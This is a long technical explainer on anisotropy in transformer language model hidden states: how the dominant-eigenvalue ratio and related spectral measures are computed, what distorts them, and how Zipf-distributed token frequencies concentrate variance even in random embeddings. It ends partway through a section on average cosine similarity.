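# Anisotropy in the hidden states of transformer language models: token frequencies, random initialisation and training

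## What hidden states are and what it means for them to be anisotropic

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network represents each piece as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and every layer changes that list. The list after a given layer is the piece's hidden state at that layer, also called an activation. It is a vector, or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

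A few directions account for much of the variation among these arrows, and sometimes one direction accounts for most of it. This unevenness is called anisotropy, a term from physics. Wood, for example, is anisotropic because it splits more easily along the grain than across it. Hidden states that varied equally in every direction would be isotropic.

### From token to hidden state

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The list of all possible tokens is the vocabulary. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which Berman and Stapleton (2026) describe step by step in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text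 into a new token, and repeats. As a result, common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector for each vocabulary entry. For a small model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, the table contains about 38 million numbers (Shravan, 2026, *Kronecker Embeddings*). Every occurrence of a token gets the same vector, whatever text surrounds it. Some models also add a vector that depends only on the token's position (*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, 2024).

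The vector then passes through the layers, a dozen in the smallest GPT-2 model. Each layer makes two additions to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write them like this, with *h* for the vector coming in:

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The plus signs are the residual connections. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the hidden state after ten layers is the original embedding plus twenty added vectors, two per layer. This matters for anisotropy because if all embeddings share a component, or if a layer adds nearly the same vector to every token, that component stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

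Attention is the part of the model that carries information from one position to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation for GPT-type models. Three matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to give each of those positions a score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The model uses these weights to average the values, and a further matrix maps the average back to the full width of the hidden state. Each layer runs several of these "heads" in parallel and adds up their outputs.

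The feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function to every entry (the original transformer set negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length.

Modern models normalise the vector before each of these two steps to control its size. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, leaves out the subtraction. LayerNorm mostly preserves a direction that thousands of tokens share, because it averages over the entries of a single vector rather than across tokens.

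After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Some models reuse the embedding table as the unembedding matrix, which is called weight tying.

Before training, a random number generator fills all these matrices, typically drawing from a bell curve or a uniform distribution with a small spread. Training then makes many small adjustments to the numbers, each of which slightly improves the model's predictions on some batch of text. In a model of 124 million parameters, Shravan measured a standard deviation of 0.020 in the embedding table at the start of training and 0.026 at the end. An untrained transformer can already process text and produce hidden states at every layer, so researchers can measure how those hidden states spread before the model has learned anything.

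### Variance along a direction

If each hidden state had only two numbers, we could plot ten thousand hidden states as points on a page. The points might form a round cloud or a long thin one. The covariance matrix summarises that shape. In two dimensions it is a 2 × 2 table with the variance of each number on the diagonal and their covariance off the diagonal. The covariance is positive when the two numbers tend to rise and fall together.

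Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of points has a variance of 5 in each coordinate and a covariance of 4. The cloud is stretched along the diagonal, even though the two variances are equal. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Here the eigenvalues are 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Their sum is 10, the same as the sum of the two original variances, so the diagonal holds 90 per cent of the total variance. This fraction, the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, is the dominant-eigenvalue ratio.

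The same arithmetic works in 768 dimensions, with 768 axes at right angles to one another, each with its own eigenvalue. If the hidden states spread evenly, every axis would hold 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13 per cent. An axis that holds 10 per cent holds about 77 times that much. Such an axis is usually a mixture of many coordinates, like the diagonal in the example, rather than a single one, so inspecting the coordinates one at a time would not reveal it.

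The cloud's position is separate from its shape. A small round cloud far from the origin, the point where all numbers are zero, has equal eigenvalues, so its variance has no preferred direction, yet the arrows from the origin to its points are almost parallel. Researchers often measure how closely vectors align by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The literature uses "anisotropy" for both nearly parallel vectors and uneven variance. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) mentions high cosine similarities as the usual sign of vectors crowding into a narrow region, and also variance that a few axes dominate. Real models frequently show both properties, and much confusion in the older papers comes from treating high cosine similarities as evidence that a few axes dominate the variance.

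### Zipf's law

The cloud of hidden states contains one point for each token position in the text run through the model, so a token that occurs often contributes many points.

Token counts are very unequal. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. In the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times and "of" 36,411 times, close to the expected half. The third word, "and", occurs 28,852 times, more than the expected 23,000 or so.

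If the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the most common token would fill nearly 9 per cent of all positions, the top ten together about a quarter, and the top hundred about 45 per cent. The rarer half of the vocabulary would share 6 per cent. In a text of a million tokens, the embedding layer would then produce about 88,000 identical vectors for the most common token, and three or four for the token at rank 25,000.

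Zipf's law also roughly holds for tokens, which are not the same as words. Berman and Stapleton applied byte-pair encoding to ordinary text collections one merge at a time, and found that the token frequencies moved closer to the law as the merges accumulated. *Length-MAX Tokenizer for Language Models* (2025) reports that frequency falls as rank to the power 1.08 for byte-pair tokens, slightly steeper than the ideal 1, and that a straight line on logarithmic scales explains 91 per cent of the variation. The fit is worst at the two ends of the ranking, and the most common tokens matter most for anisotropy. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, followed a small GPT-style model through training and computed a quantity that works out to one divided by the most common token's share of the text. It stayed around 26, so the most common token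 made up about 4 per cent of the text. That is less than half of what the ideal law gives, but still some 2,000 times the share each token would have if all the tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary were equally common.

### How researchers came upon anisotropy

Anisotropy was first observed in static word vectors, which preceded transformers and give each word the same vector in every context. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined word2vec, GloVe and several other sets, most of them with 300 dimensions. In each set, the average of all the vectors was far from zero, and its length was between a sixth and a half that of a typical vector. After subtracting this average, they found that about 8 of the 300 directions accounted for much of the remaining length of most vectors. Position along the two strongest directions tracked how common a word was. The vectors had come to encode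 frequency in training; repetition cannot explain the pattern, because Mu and Viswanath counted each word once, however often it occurs in text. Removing the average and the top few directions improved the vectors on most tests of word similarity, which encouraged the view that the dominant directions were a defect.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found something similar in a transformer they had trained to translate English into German. The rows of its embedding table lay in a narrow cone, and nearly every pair of words had a positive cosine similarity, whereas the rows of word2vec spread out around the origin. They called this clustering the representation degeneration problem and traced it to the way training treats rare words. They studied the embedding table, which also served as their model's output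 matrix, and discussed hidden states only to explain the problem.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, turned to the hidden states themselves. He ran sentences through two transformers, BERT and GPT-2, and through ELMo, an older kind of network, and compared the vectors of randomly chosen words from different contexts. In an isotropic space their average cosine similarity would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then climbed until, in the last layer, two random words had nearly parallel vectors. A blog post, *GPT-2's Anisotropic Antics*, gives a feel for how extreme this is: a sentence about evolution and one about cooking mushrooms, each averaged over its tokens, had a cosine similarity of 0.998 in GPT-2's last layer. (Averaging over a sentence inflates the figure somewhat, because differences between tokens cancel.)

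Ethayarajh found higher anisotropy in almost all the later layers than in the input layers, and concluded that it was inherent to mixing in context, or at least a by-product of it. He could not tell which from his evidence, because all three networks had finished training, and comparing the layers of a trained model does not separate the effects of architecture from those of training. An average cosine near 1 also does not show how the variance is distributed around the shared direction.

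### Text, architecture or learning

For some years the usual explanation, following Gao and colleagues, was that training on skewed token frequencies causes anisotropy. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) asked whether the cause lies in the data, the architecture or the training procedure. They found high cosine similarities in models that process single characters or bytes, and in models of speech, where rare words cannot be the direct cause. They also found a tendency towards anisotropy in transformer layers with random weights. Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that in whole untrained transformers, under mild conditions on the token frequencies, the vectors that enter the attention and MLP steps already concentrate on few directions, however wide the model is.

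There are therefore three possible causes, and the question is how much of the concentration in a trained model each accounts for. Their contributions need not simply add up. For example, training might remove the concentration that random weights produce and create another of the same size in a different direction. The dominant-eigenvalue ratio would then hardly change, even though the concentration had a different source and direction.

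Researchers have also changed their views on whether anisotropy is harmful. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), they first treated it as a defect because it makes unrelated texts look similar, makes information harder to read from hidden states and distorts similarity search. Later work suggested that a model may benefit from working in few dimensions, and that spreading hidden states perfectly evenly can be incompatible with the clusters a classifier needs. Attempts to reduce anisotropy have not settled the question. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* cites about as many studies where these attempts did nothing or made performance worse as studies where they helped.

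Anisotropy also matters to people who study how models work internally, because much of their work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, so that the component of a hidden state along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this one of the field's core hypotheses, well supported for some concepts and contradicted by others. A researcher working on this assumption might find that one direction accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in a model's hidden states, and infer that the direction represents something important the model has learned. If a copy of the model with random weights gives a similar figure on the same text, the 60 per cent is no evidence for that inference, and the researcher needs some other reason to believe it.

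## How the dominant-eigenvalue ratio is measured

The dominant-eigenvalue ratio, which is the share of variance along the top direction, depends heavily on choices researchers make before computing it. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured it in the middle layer of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and got 0.995. With the same model and text, rescaling every hidden state to the same length reduced the ratio to 0.058.

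### From text to ratio

The measurement has five steps:

1. Choose a text and run it through the model.
2. Record the hidden state at each token position after one chosen layer. Stack these *n* vectors as the rows of a matrix *X*, which has *d* columns, one per dimension.
3. Subtract the average row from every row, or leave the rows as they are.
4. Compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of *X*. The square of each one is the sum, over all rows, of the squared component along one axis.
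5. Divide the largest square by the sum of all the squares: σ₁² / Σσᵢ².

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, give the measure in this form and subtract the average in step 3. They used text from English Wikipedia, computed the ratio on batches of at least 4,096 hidden states, and averaged the results. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are σᵢ²/(*n* − 1). The factor *n* − 1 cancels in the division, so the measure equals the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. It ranges from 1/*d*, when every direction has equal variance, to 1.

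The ratio is still used in this form. In *TGO-I*, the first report of their Transformer Geometry Observatory, Kapil and Upla (2026) compute it for a transformer that classifies images. They ran 1,000 images through the model, each cut into 197 tokens, which gave a matrix of 197,000 rows and 384 columns per layer. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) collect data in the same way from language models, but use the longer vectors inside the MLP. Every token position in a batch becomes one row, and token order is ignored.

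Other papers skip the subtraction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, cite Razzhigaev and colleagues for the measure but apply the formula directly to the hidden states. They also compute it separately for each text and then average the results, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues use large batches. The formula in *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) also omits the subtraction. All of these papers call their quantity "anisotropy", but their numbers may not be comparable.

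Some software divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the eigenvalues, a choice that is rarely mentioned. Wang advises against this step because it erases the differences in variance between coordinates, which are part of what the ratio should capture.

### Subtracting the average

Let *μ* be the average hidden state and Σ the covariance matrix. If the researcher leaves the average in, the eigenvalues come from a different matrix:

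*M* = Σ + *μμ*ᵀ

The added term is large only in the direction of the average, where it contributes |*μ*|². The eigenvalues of *M* sum to the average squared length of the hidden states. Dividing |*μ*|² by this sum gives the mean share, the fraction due to the average, and the remaining fraction is due to variance.

The centred ratio is the one computed from Σ, and the uncentred ratio the one computed from *M*. The uncentred ratio can never be smaller than the mean share. To see why, take any vector *v* of length 1. The energy along *v* is *v*ᵀ*Mv*, and the largest eigenvalue of *M* is the maximum of this quantity over all choices of *v*. Choosing *v* along the average gives |*μ*|² plus whatever variance lies in that direction, so the largest eigenvalue is at least |*μ*|². Dividing by the energy gives the bound. There is also a ceiling, because the largest eigenvalue of a sum is at most the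 sum of the largest eigenvalues:

mean share ≤ uncentred ratio ≤ mean share + (1 − mean share) × centred ratio

Suppose, for example, that every hidden state in a 768-dimensional model is the sum of a fixed offset, the same for all tokens and holding 46 per cent of the energy, and a random part with equal variance in every direction. The random part adds 0.07 per cent of the energy to each direction, including that of the offset, so the uncentred ratio is 0.4607. Subtracting the average leaves only the random part, and the centred ratio is 1/768, or 0.0013, the lowest value it can take. The same layer would therefore be described as strongly anisotropic or perfectly isotropic depending on whether the average is subtracted.

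Real models lie between these extremes. Wang rescales all last-layer vectors of Qwen3-0.6B to a squared length of 1,024. Before any fine-tuning, their total variance is 649.6, so the average vector accounts for 37 per cent of the energy. The centred ratio is 0.13, and the two bounds place the uncentred ratio between 0.37 and 0.45.

Both versions are useful because the centred ratio describes how hidden states differ from one another, while the uncentred ratio also reflects what they have in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which compares the variety of texts that language models write, subtracts the average because it would otherwise dominate the spectrum and hide the shape of the spread. Subtracting the average can reverse a trend. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B three times with a learning rate that was far too high and tracked RankMe, a related measure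 that estimates how many directions the hidden states use. RankMe fell in all three runs with the average subtracted, but rose in two of them without subtraction.

### Average cosine similarity

Ethayarajh's measure, the average cosine similarity between hidden states of random words, has a simple connection to the mean share. Rescale every hidden state to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors *u* and *u′* is just their product *u* · *u′*. If the two are independent draws, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

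E[*u* · *u′*] = E[*u*] · E[*u′*] = |E[*u*]|²

The average cosine is thus the squared length of the average vector. Because the rescaled vectors all have length 1, their energy is 1, so the average cosine is also their mean share and therefore a lower bound on their uncentred ratio. Ethayarajh's value of about 0.6 for the middle layers of GPT-2 implies an uncentred ratio of at least about 0.6 once the vectors are rescaled to equal length, but it implies nothing about the centred ratio.

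Wang writes the same relation the other way round: for vectors of squared length *d*, the average cosine is exactly 1 − tr Σ/*d*, where tr Σ is the total variance. The formula doesn't depend on how that variance is distributed over directions. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, object to average cosine similarity on these grounds, pointing out that it is 0 whenever the mean of the hidden states is at the origin, however they are spread around it. For example, if half of the hidden states point in one direction and the other half point in exactly the opposite direction, their average cosine is 0, which on Ethayarajh's reading means perfect isotropy, even though all the variance lies along a single direction.

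The two measures also differ when the vectors have unequal lengths. The average cosine gives each vector the same weight, whereas the ratio weights each by its squared length. One extremely long vector among a thousand hardly changes the average cosine but can push the ratio close to 1.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, define the mean-norm ratio as the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Its square equals the mean share if all vectors have the same length and is larger otherwise. In CodeLlama, one of their three models, the lowest mean-norm ratio in any layer was 0.85 and the lowest average cosine was 0.74. The square of 0.85 is 0.72, so the two measures give nearly the same information.

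### Measures that use the whole spectrum

The ratio uses only the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues. Several other measures also depend on how the remaining variance is spread. The table below lists the common ones, where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of the variance along axis *i* and *p*₁ is the dominant-eigenvalue ratio. The last column gives their values for 768 dimensions when one direction holds 60 per cent of the variance, the other 767 share the rest equally, and the hidden states average to zero.

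| Measure | Formula | Equal variance everywhere | One direction at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-eigenvalue ratio | *p*₁ | 0.0013 | 0.6 |
| Stable rank | 1/*p*₁ | 768 | 1.7 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ*p*ᵢ² | 768 | 2.8 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ*p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) | 768 | 28 |
| IsoScore* | (participation ratio − 1)/(*d* − 1) | 1 | 0.002 |

Stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank all estimate the number of directions in use, and for the same data they always increase in that order. (Stable rank is usually computed without subtracting the mean, which makes it the inverse of the uncentred ratio.) They differ in how much weight they give to the many small eigenvalues. In the example, the 767 weak directions together hold 40 per cent of the variance. They barely affect the participation ratio, because squaring makes their small fractions negligible, but they raise the effective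 rank to 28. A paper that reports an effective rank of 28 may therefore be describing the same layer as one that reports a dominant direction with 60 per cent of the variance.

"Stable rank" and "effective rank" do not have standard definitions. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses the formulas in the table for hidden states. Kapil and Upla define "stable rank" as the sum of the squared eigenvalues over the square of the largest, which would be 1.0006 in the example instead of 1.7. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the inverse of the centred ratio. Like RankMe, *Latent Thinking Optimization* computes effective rank from the singular values instead of their squares. This reduces the dominant direction's share of the total and raises the example's effective rank from 28 to about 690.

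Wang found such a gap in a real model, Qwen3-0.6B. At the middle layer, where the centred ratio was 0.995, the effective rank from eigenvalues was 1.06 and RankMe with the average subtracted was 121. Both rank figures are correct, but the effective rank is already too close to its minimum of 1 to be used to detect further concentration in that layer.

Rudman and Eickhoff designed IsoScore* so that they could raise or lower isotropy during training, which requires a measure that changes smoothly with the hidden states. They rescale the list of eigenvalues to length √*d*, take its distance from a list of ones, and convert that distance into a score from 0 (one direction holds all the variance) to 1 (all directions have equal variance). Bernas and colleagues found that this procedure reduces to the short formula in the table, so IsoScore* is a rescaled participation ratio. On this scale, a fairly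 strong direction can leave the score high. In one of Rudman and Eickhoff's tests with artificial data in 768 dimensions, the top direction had ten times the variance of nearly all the others, and the correct score was still 0.86.

### What distorts the number

A finite sample never looks perfectly isotropic, even if the distribution behind it is. By chance some directions get more variance than others, and the largest eigenvalue picks out the luckiest one. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, use as their baseline for unstructured data, gives the size of the effect. For *n* independent samples with variance σ² in each of *d* dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is about σ²(1 + √(*d*/*n*))². The eigenvalues sum to about *d*σ², so the ratio is about

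(1 + √(*d*/*n*))² / *d*

With 768 samples in 768 dimensions this is 4/768, or 0.52 per cent, four times the true value of 0.13 per cent. It falls to 0.27 per cent with 4,096 samples and to 0.16 per cent with 76,800. A single text of 100 tokens gives 1.9 per cent. These errors matter when testing whether a layer is close to isotropic, but they are too small to produce a ratio of 0.6. The real error is likely to be larger than the formula gives, because tokens from the same document resemble one another and so are not independent. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) handles the problem by comparing its results with random Gaussian data that have the same number of samples and dimensions.

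Small samples distort the measures that use the whole spectrum more severely. For isotropic data with as many samples as dimensions, the participation ratio is about half its true value, and IsoScore* is about 0.5 instead of 1. Rudman and Eickhoff warn that this problem affects nearly all earlier work on isotropy. They correct for it by mixing the covariance matrix of the small sample with one from a much larger sample of the same data, which made IsoScore* far more stable even with 700 points in 768 dimensions.

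Researchers must also choose whether to count each vocabulary entry once, as Mu and Viswanath did with words, or once per occurrence in a text. Studies of hidden states normally use one row per occurrence, and Bernas and colleagues note that frequent tokens then have a disproportionate influence on the extracted directions. At the embedding layer, if the most common token makes up 4 per cent of a text and all vectors have equal length, that token's direction must hold at least 4 per cent of the energy. If each entry in a 50,000-token vocabulary is counted once instead, the same vector is only one row in 50,000.

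In many trained models, the hidden state at the first position of a text grows hundreds or thousands of times longer than the rest in the middle layers, an example of a massive activation, and can dominate the ratio. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a lower bound on this effect. Let *c* be the squared length of the first vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the uncentred ratio is at least *c*/(*c* + 1), and higher if the other vectors partly align with the first. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a first vector 100 times as long as each of the others gives *c* = 9.8 and a ratio of at least 0.91. At 1,000 times the length, the ratio is at least 0.999. Subtracting the average does not remove the effect, because one vector in 1,024 contributes only about a thousandth of itself to the average and so remains almost as long as before. A ratio this high describes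 a single token position, and a researcher would have to leave that position out to find out whether the other 1,023 hidden states are isotropic.

This also explains the two figures for Qwen3-0.6B. Wang attributes the 0.995 to massive activations. Rescaling every hidden state to the same length gives the extreme ones no more weight than the rest, and the ratio drops to 0.058. At the last layer, rescaling made almost no difference (0.134 before, 0.131 after), because Wang measured that layer after the model's final normalisation, which had already evened out the lengths. Whether to rescale depends on the question. Attention and the MLP take normalised hidden states as input, so the rescaled figure is closer to what they receive, though not identical, because the model's normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.

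Many studies average the hidden states over a whole text before measuring anything, which can change the result a great deal because differences between tokens cancel. In the earlier example, a fixed offset holds 46 per cent of the energy. Averaging over 100 tokens whose random parts are independent reduces the variance to a hundredth and raises the mean share, which is roughly the average cosine, from 0.46 to 0.99. The centred ratio stays at 1/768 because the variance shrinks equally in every direction. Tokens in a real text share a topic and a style, so less cancels, but averaging still raises the mean share. Diera and colleagues average over whole programs in all their measurements, and this must account for some of the high cosines they report, between 0.74 and 0.98 across three models.

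Averaging hidden states over texts of different lengths creates a further problem, because more of the variation between tokens cancels out in longer texts. Diera and colleagues compared solutions to the same programming tasks in several languages. The average solution had about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. In one model, the rank correlation between a programming language's average program length and its similarity to English problem descriptions was as high as 0.96. They therefore restricted their comparisons to programs of 200 to 800 characters.

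### How much concentration, and where

Every measure in the table depends only on the eigenvalues. Rotating all the hidden states together changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues, so the measures stay the same. Bernas and colleagues point out that two datasets with the same eigenvalues get the same IsoScore* even if their variance lies in entirely different directions.

They illustrate the consequences with four eigenvalues, 100, 10, 1 and 0.001. The first direction holds 90.1 per cent of the variance, the first two together hold 99.1 per cent, and IsoScore* is 0.073. Suppose a researcher removes two directions suspected of causing the anisotropy, expecting the score to rise. Even if the suspicion is correct and these are the top two, the score falls to about 0.002 over the two remaining dimensions, because their eigenvalues, 1 and 0.001, are more unequal than the original four.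 Yet these two dimensions account for less than 1 per cent of the original variance. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the anisotropy lay elsewhere.

Researchers have to compare eigenvectors to find out whether training has kept a model's dominant direction or replaced it with an equally strong one. Bernas and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the leading eigenvectors of successive checkpoints in a training run. An absolute value near 1 means that the direction has barely changed, while two random directions in 768 dimensions typically give about 0.03. This works within one training run because the coordinates keep their identity from one checkpoint to the next. Two models that started from different random weights have unrelated coordinates, so it is more useful to compare which tokens lie far out along each model's dominant direction.

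A researcher can also test whether a candidate direction, such as one that tracks token frequency, is the dominant one by dividing the variance along it by the total variance. If the result is close to the dominant-eigenvalue ratio, and the second eigenvalue is much smaller than the first, the candidate must nearly coincide with the dominant direction. If the two eigenvalues are close, the test fails, because many different directions hold almost the same share of the variance and a slightly different sample of text could change which one holds the most.

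## Theory: what skewed token frequencies do to random embeddings

A very common token makes a text's cloud of vectors uneven even when every number in the embedding table is random, because all occurrences of that token have the same vector. Davis and Drusvyatskiy turned this into a theorem about the stable rank, which is the inverse of the uncentred ratio. Their limit depends on the text only through the frequency of its most common token.

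### Counting tokens

The simplest version of the result uses one-hot vectors instead of embeddings. A token's one-hot vector has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. If each word is one token, the text "to be or not to be" has six tokens and a vocabulary of four, so it gives six one-hot vectors in four dimensions.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy make these vectors the columns of a matrix *H*. (Using columns instead of rows leaves the singular values unchanged.) The diagonal entries of *HH*ᵀ are the number of times each token occurs. All other entries are zero, because each one-hot vector has only one 1. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, here 2, 2, 1 and 1. The largest is 2 and the sum is 6, so the uncentred ratio is 1/3 and the stable rank is 3.

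In a text of *n* tokens, let *p*max be the fraction of positions that the most common token fills. The largest eigenvalue is *n p*max and the sum is *n*, which gives

st(*H*) = *n* / (*n p*max) = 1/*p*max

This holds exactly for any text. Neither the order of the tokens nor the frequencies of the less common ones make any difference.

### From one-hot vectors to random embeddings

Embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has entries. At most 768 vectors can stand at right angles to one another in 768 dimensions, so a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens cannot keep the perfect separation of one-hot vectors. Davis and Drusvyatskiy assume that each embedding consists of *d* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Write *X* for the matrix of embedded tokens, *m* for the number of distinct tokens in the text and ε for a tolerance between 0 and 1. They prove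 that

st(*X*) ≤ (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) × 1/*p*max

with probability at least 1 − 2*m* exp(−*c*ε²*d*), where *c* is a fixed constant, provided that *d* is at least some constant times (log *m*)/ε².

They first show that all the embeddings have nearly the same length. The squared length of an embedding is the sum of *d* squared normal draws and averages *d*. High and low draws largely cancel, so in 768 dimensions the typical deviation from *d* is only about 5 per cent. The chance of a deviation larger than ε*d* falls exponentially as *d* grows. The probability that any of the *m* distinct tokens has a squared length outside the range from (1 − ε)*d* to (1 + ε)*d* is at most *m* times this chance. If none does, the energy of the whole text is at most (1 + ε)*dn*.

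The proof then needs a direction that holds a lot of this energy, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy take the embedding of the most common token. All *n p*max occurrences of that token lie exactly along it and contribute at least (1 − ε)*d* × *n p*max. The other tokens can only add to this, because energy is a sum of squares. The top direction holds at least as much energy as any other direction, so

uncentred ratio ≥ (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) × *p*max

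and turning both sides upside down gives the lemma.

Models usually start from much smaller numbers, with a standard deviation of around 0.02, but the scale cancels in the division. The tolerance ε matters more, because it has to be about 0.23 to cover all 50,257 lengths in 768 dimensions, which lowers the guaranteed ratio to 0.63 *p*max. This guarantee is pessimistic, because nearly all the extreme lengths belong to rare tokens, which contribute very little to the total. In practice the error comes mostly from the length of the most common token's embedding and is usually around 5 per cent.

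The proof uses randomness only to control the vectors' lengths. If all the vectors have exactly the same length, the factor in front of 1/*p*max becomes 1 and the bound holds for any embeddings, trained or untrained. RMSNorm gives all vectors the same length, so the vectors that enter the first attention step have a stable rank of at most 1/*p*max, as long as the normalisation does not also rescale individual coordinates by learned factors.

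The lemma gives only an upper bound on the stable rank, so the top direction could hold far more than *p*max. For random embeddings, it holds only slightly more. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) uses the fact that the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has variance 1/*d*, so the embeddings of different tokens are nearly at right angles. If the cosines were all exactly zero, the eigenvalues would be proportional to the token frequencies, as they are for one-hot vectors. In 768 dimensions, every other token has on average 1/768 of its energy along the most common token's direction, which raises the top direction's share by about 0.12 percentage points.

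### The numbers under Zipf's law

To turn the theorem into a prediction, we need *p*max. Under a power law with exponent *s*, the frequency of the token at rank *i* is

*p*ᵢ = *i*⁻ˢ / (1 + 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ + … + *V*⁻ˢ)

where *V* is the vocabulary size. The most common token has *i* = 1, so 1/*p*max is just the sum in the denominator. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) takes *s* = 1 as the case most relevant to text. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the sum is then 11.40, and *p*max is 0.088. One direction holds about 9 per cent of the energy, where an even spread over 768 dimensions would give it 0.13 per cent.

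The result is sensitive to the exponent. In the text that Davis and Drusvyatskiy used to train NanoGPT, their small GPT-style model, the most common token makes up about 4 per cent of all tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.86. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) fits an exponent of 0.935 to WikiText-2, a collection of about two million words. *Length-MAX Tokenizer for Language Models* reports 1.08 for byte-pair tokens. The table shows the results for each exponent. Its last column gives the expected cosine between the embeddings at two random positions, which equals the sum of the squared frequencies.

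| Token frequencies | Vocabulary | Most common token | 1/*p*max | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 50,257 | 0.002 per cent | 50,257 | 0.00002 |
| Exponent 0.86 | 50,257 | 3.9 per cent | 26 | 0.003 |
| Exponent 0.935 | 33,277 | 6.5 per cent | 15 | 0.008 |
| Exponent 1 | 50,257 | 8.8 per cent | 11 | 0.013 |
| Exponent 1.08 | 50,257 | 12.8 per cent | 8 | 0.025 |

A fitted exponent gives a poor estimate of *p*max, which can be found by counting the most common token if the text is available. Berman and Stapleton found that the power law holds best at middle ranks. They anchored their calculations to a token near rank 500 because the few most common words are often more frequent than the curve predicts. In the NanoGPT data, the most common token is far less frequent than a curve with exponent 1 predicts. Davis and Drusvyatskiy calculated their exponent of 0.86 from *p*max,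 so it doesn't show whether the rest of the frequencies follow a power law.

With equal frequencies the lemma gives no information, because it limits the stable rank to 50,257 and the stable rank can never exceed 768 in 768 dimensions. For 50,257 independent embeddings, each counted once, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a ratio of 0.16 per cent for the top direction, slightly above an even spread. On text that follows Zipf's law with exponent 1, the same random table has a ratio of about 9 per cent, entirely because tokens repeat.

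With token frequencies of this kind, the energies of the top directions fall off roughly as the frequencies do, so no single direction dominates. When the exponent is 1, even the top ten directions together hold only about a quarter of the total energy. If a trained model has 60 per cent of its variance in one direction, token frequencies acting on random embeddings explain only a small part of that share, unless the text is very repetitive.

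In ordinary web text the full stop, the comma and "the" are almost equally common. Suppose they make up 3.8, 3.6 and 3.4 per cent of the positions. Random differences in the lengths of their embeddings can then change the order of their contributions, and small overlaps between the embeddings mix their directions. The top direction is therefore a blend of the three that changes with the random seed. The ratio changes much less, perhaps by a tenth.

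### Average cosine and subtracting the mean

Average cosine similarity barely registers this concentration. Draw two positions at random from a long text. With probability *p*ᵢ² both hold token *i*, and then their embeddings are identical and have a cosine of 1. If they hold different tokens, the cosine averages zero over random embeddings. Summing over the vocabulary gives

expected cosine = Σ*p*ᵢ²

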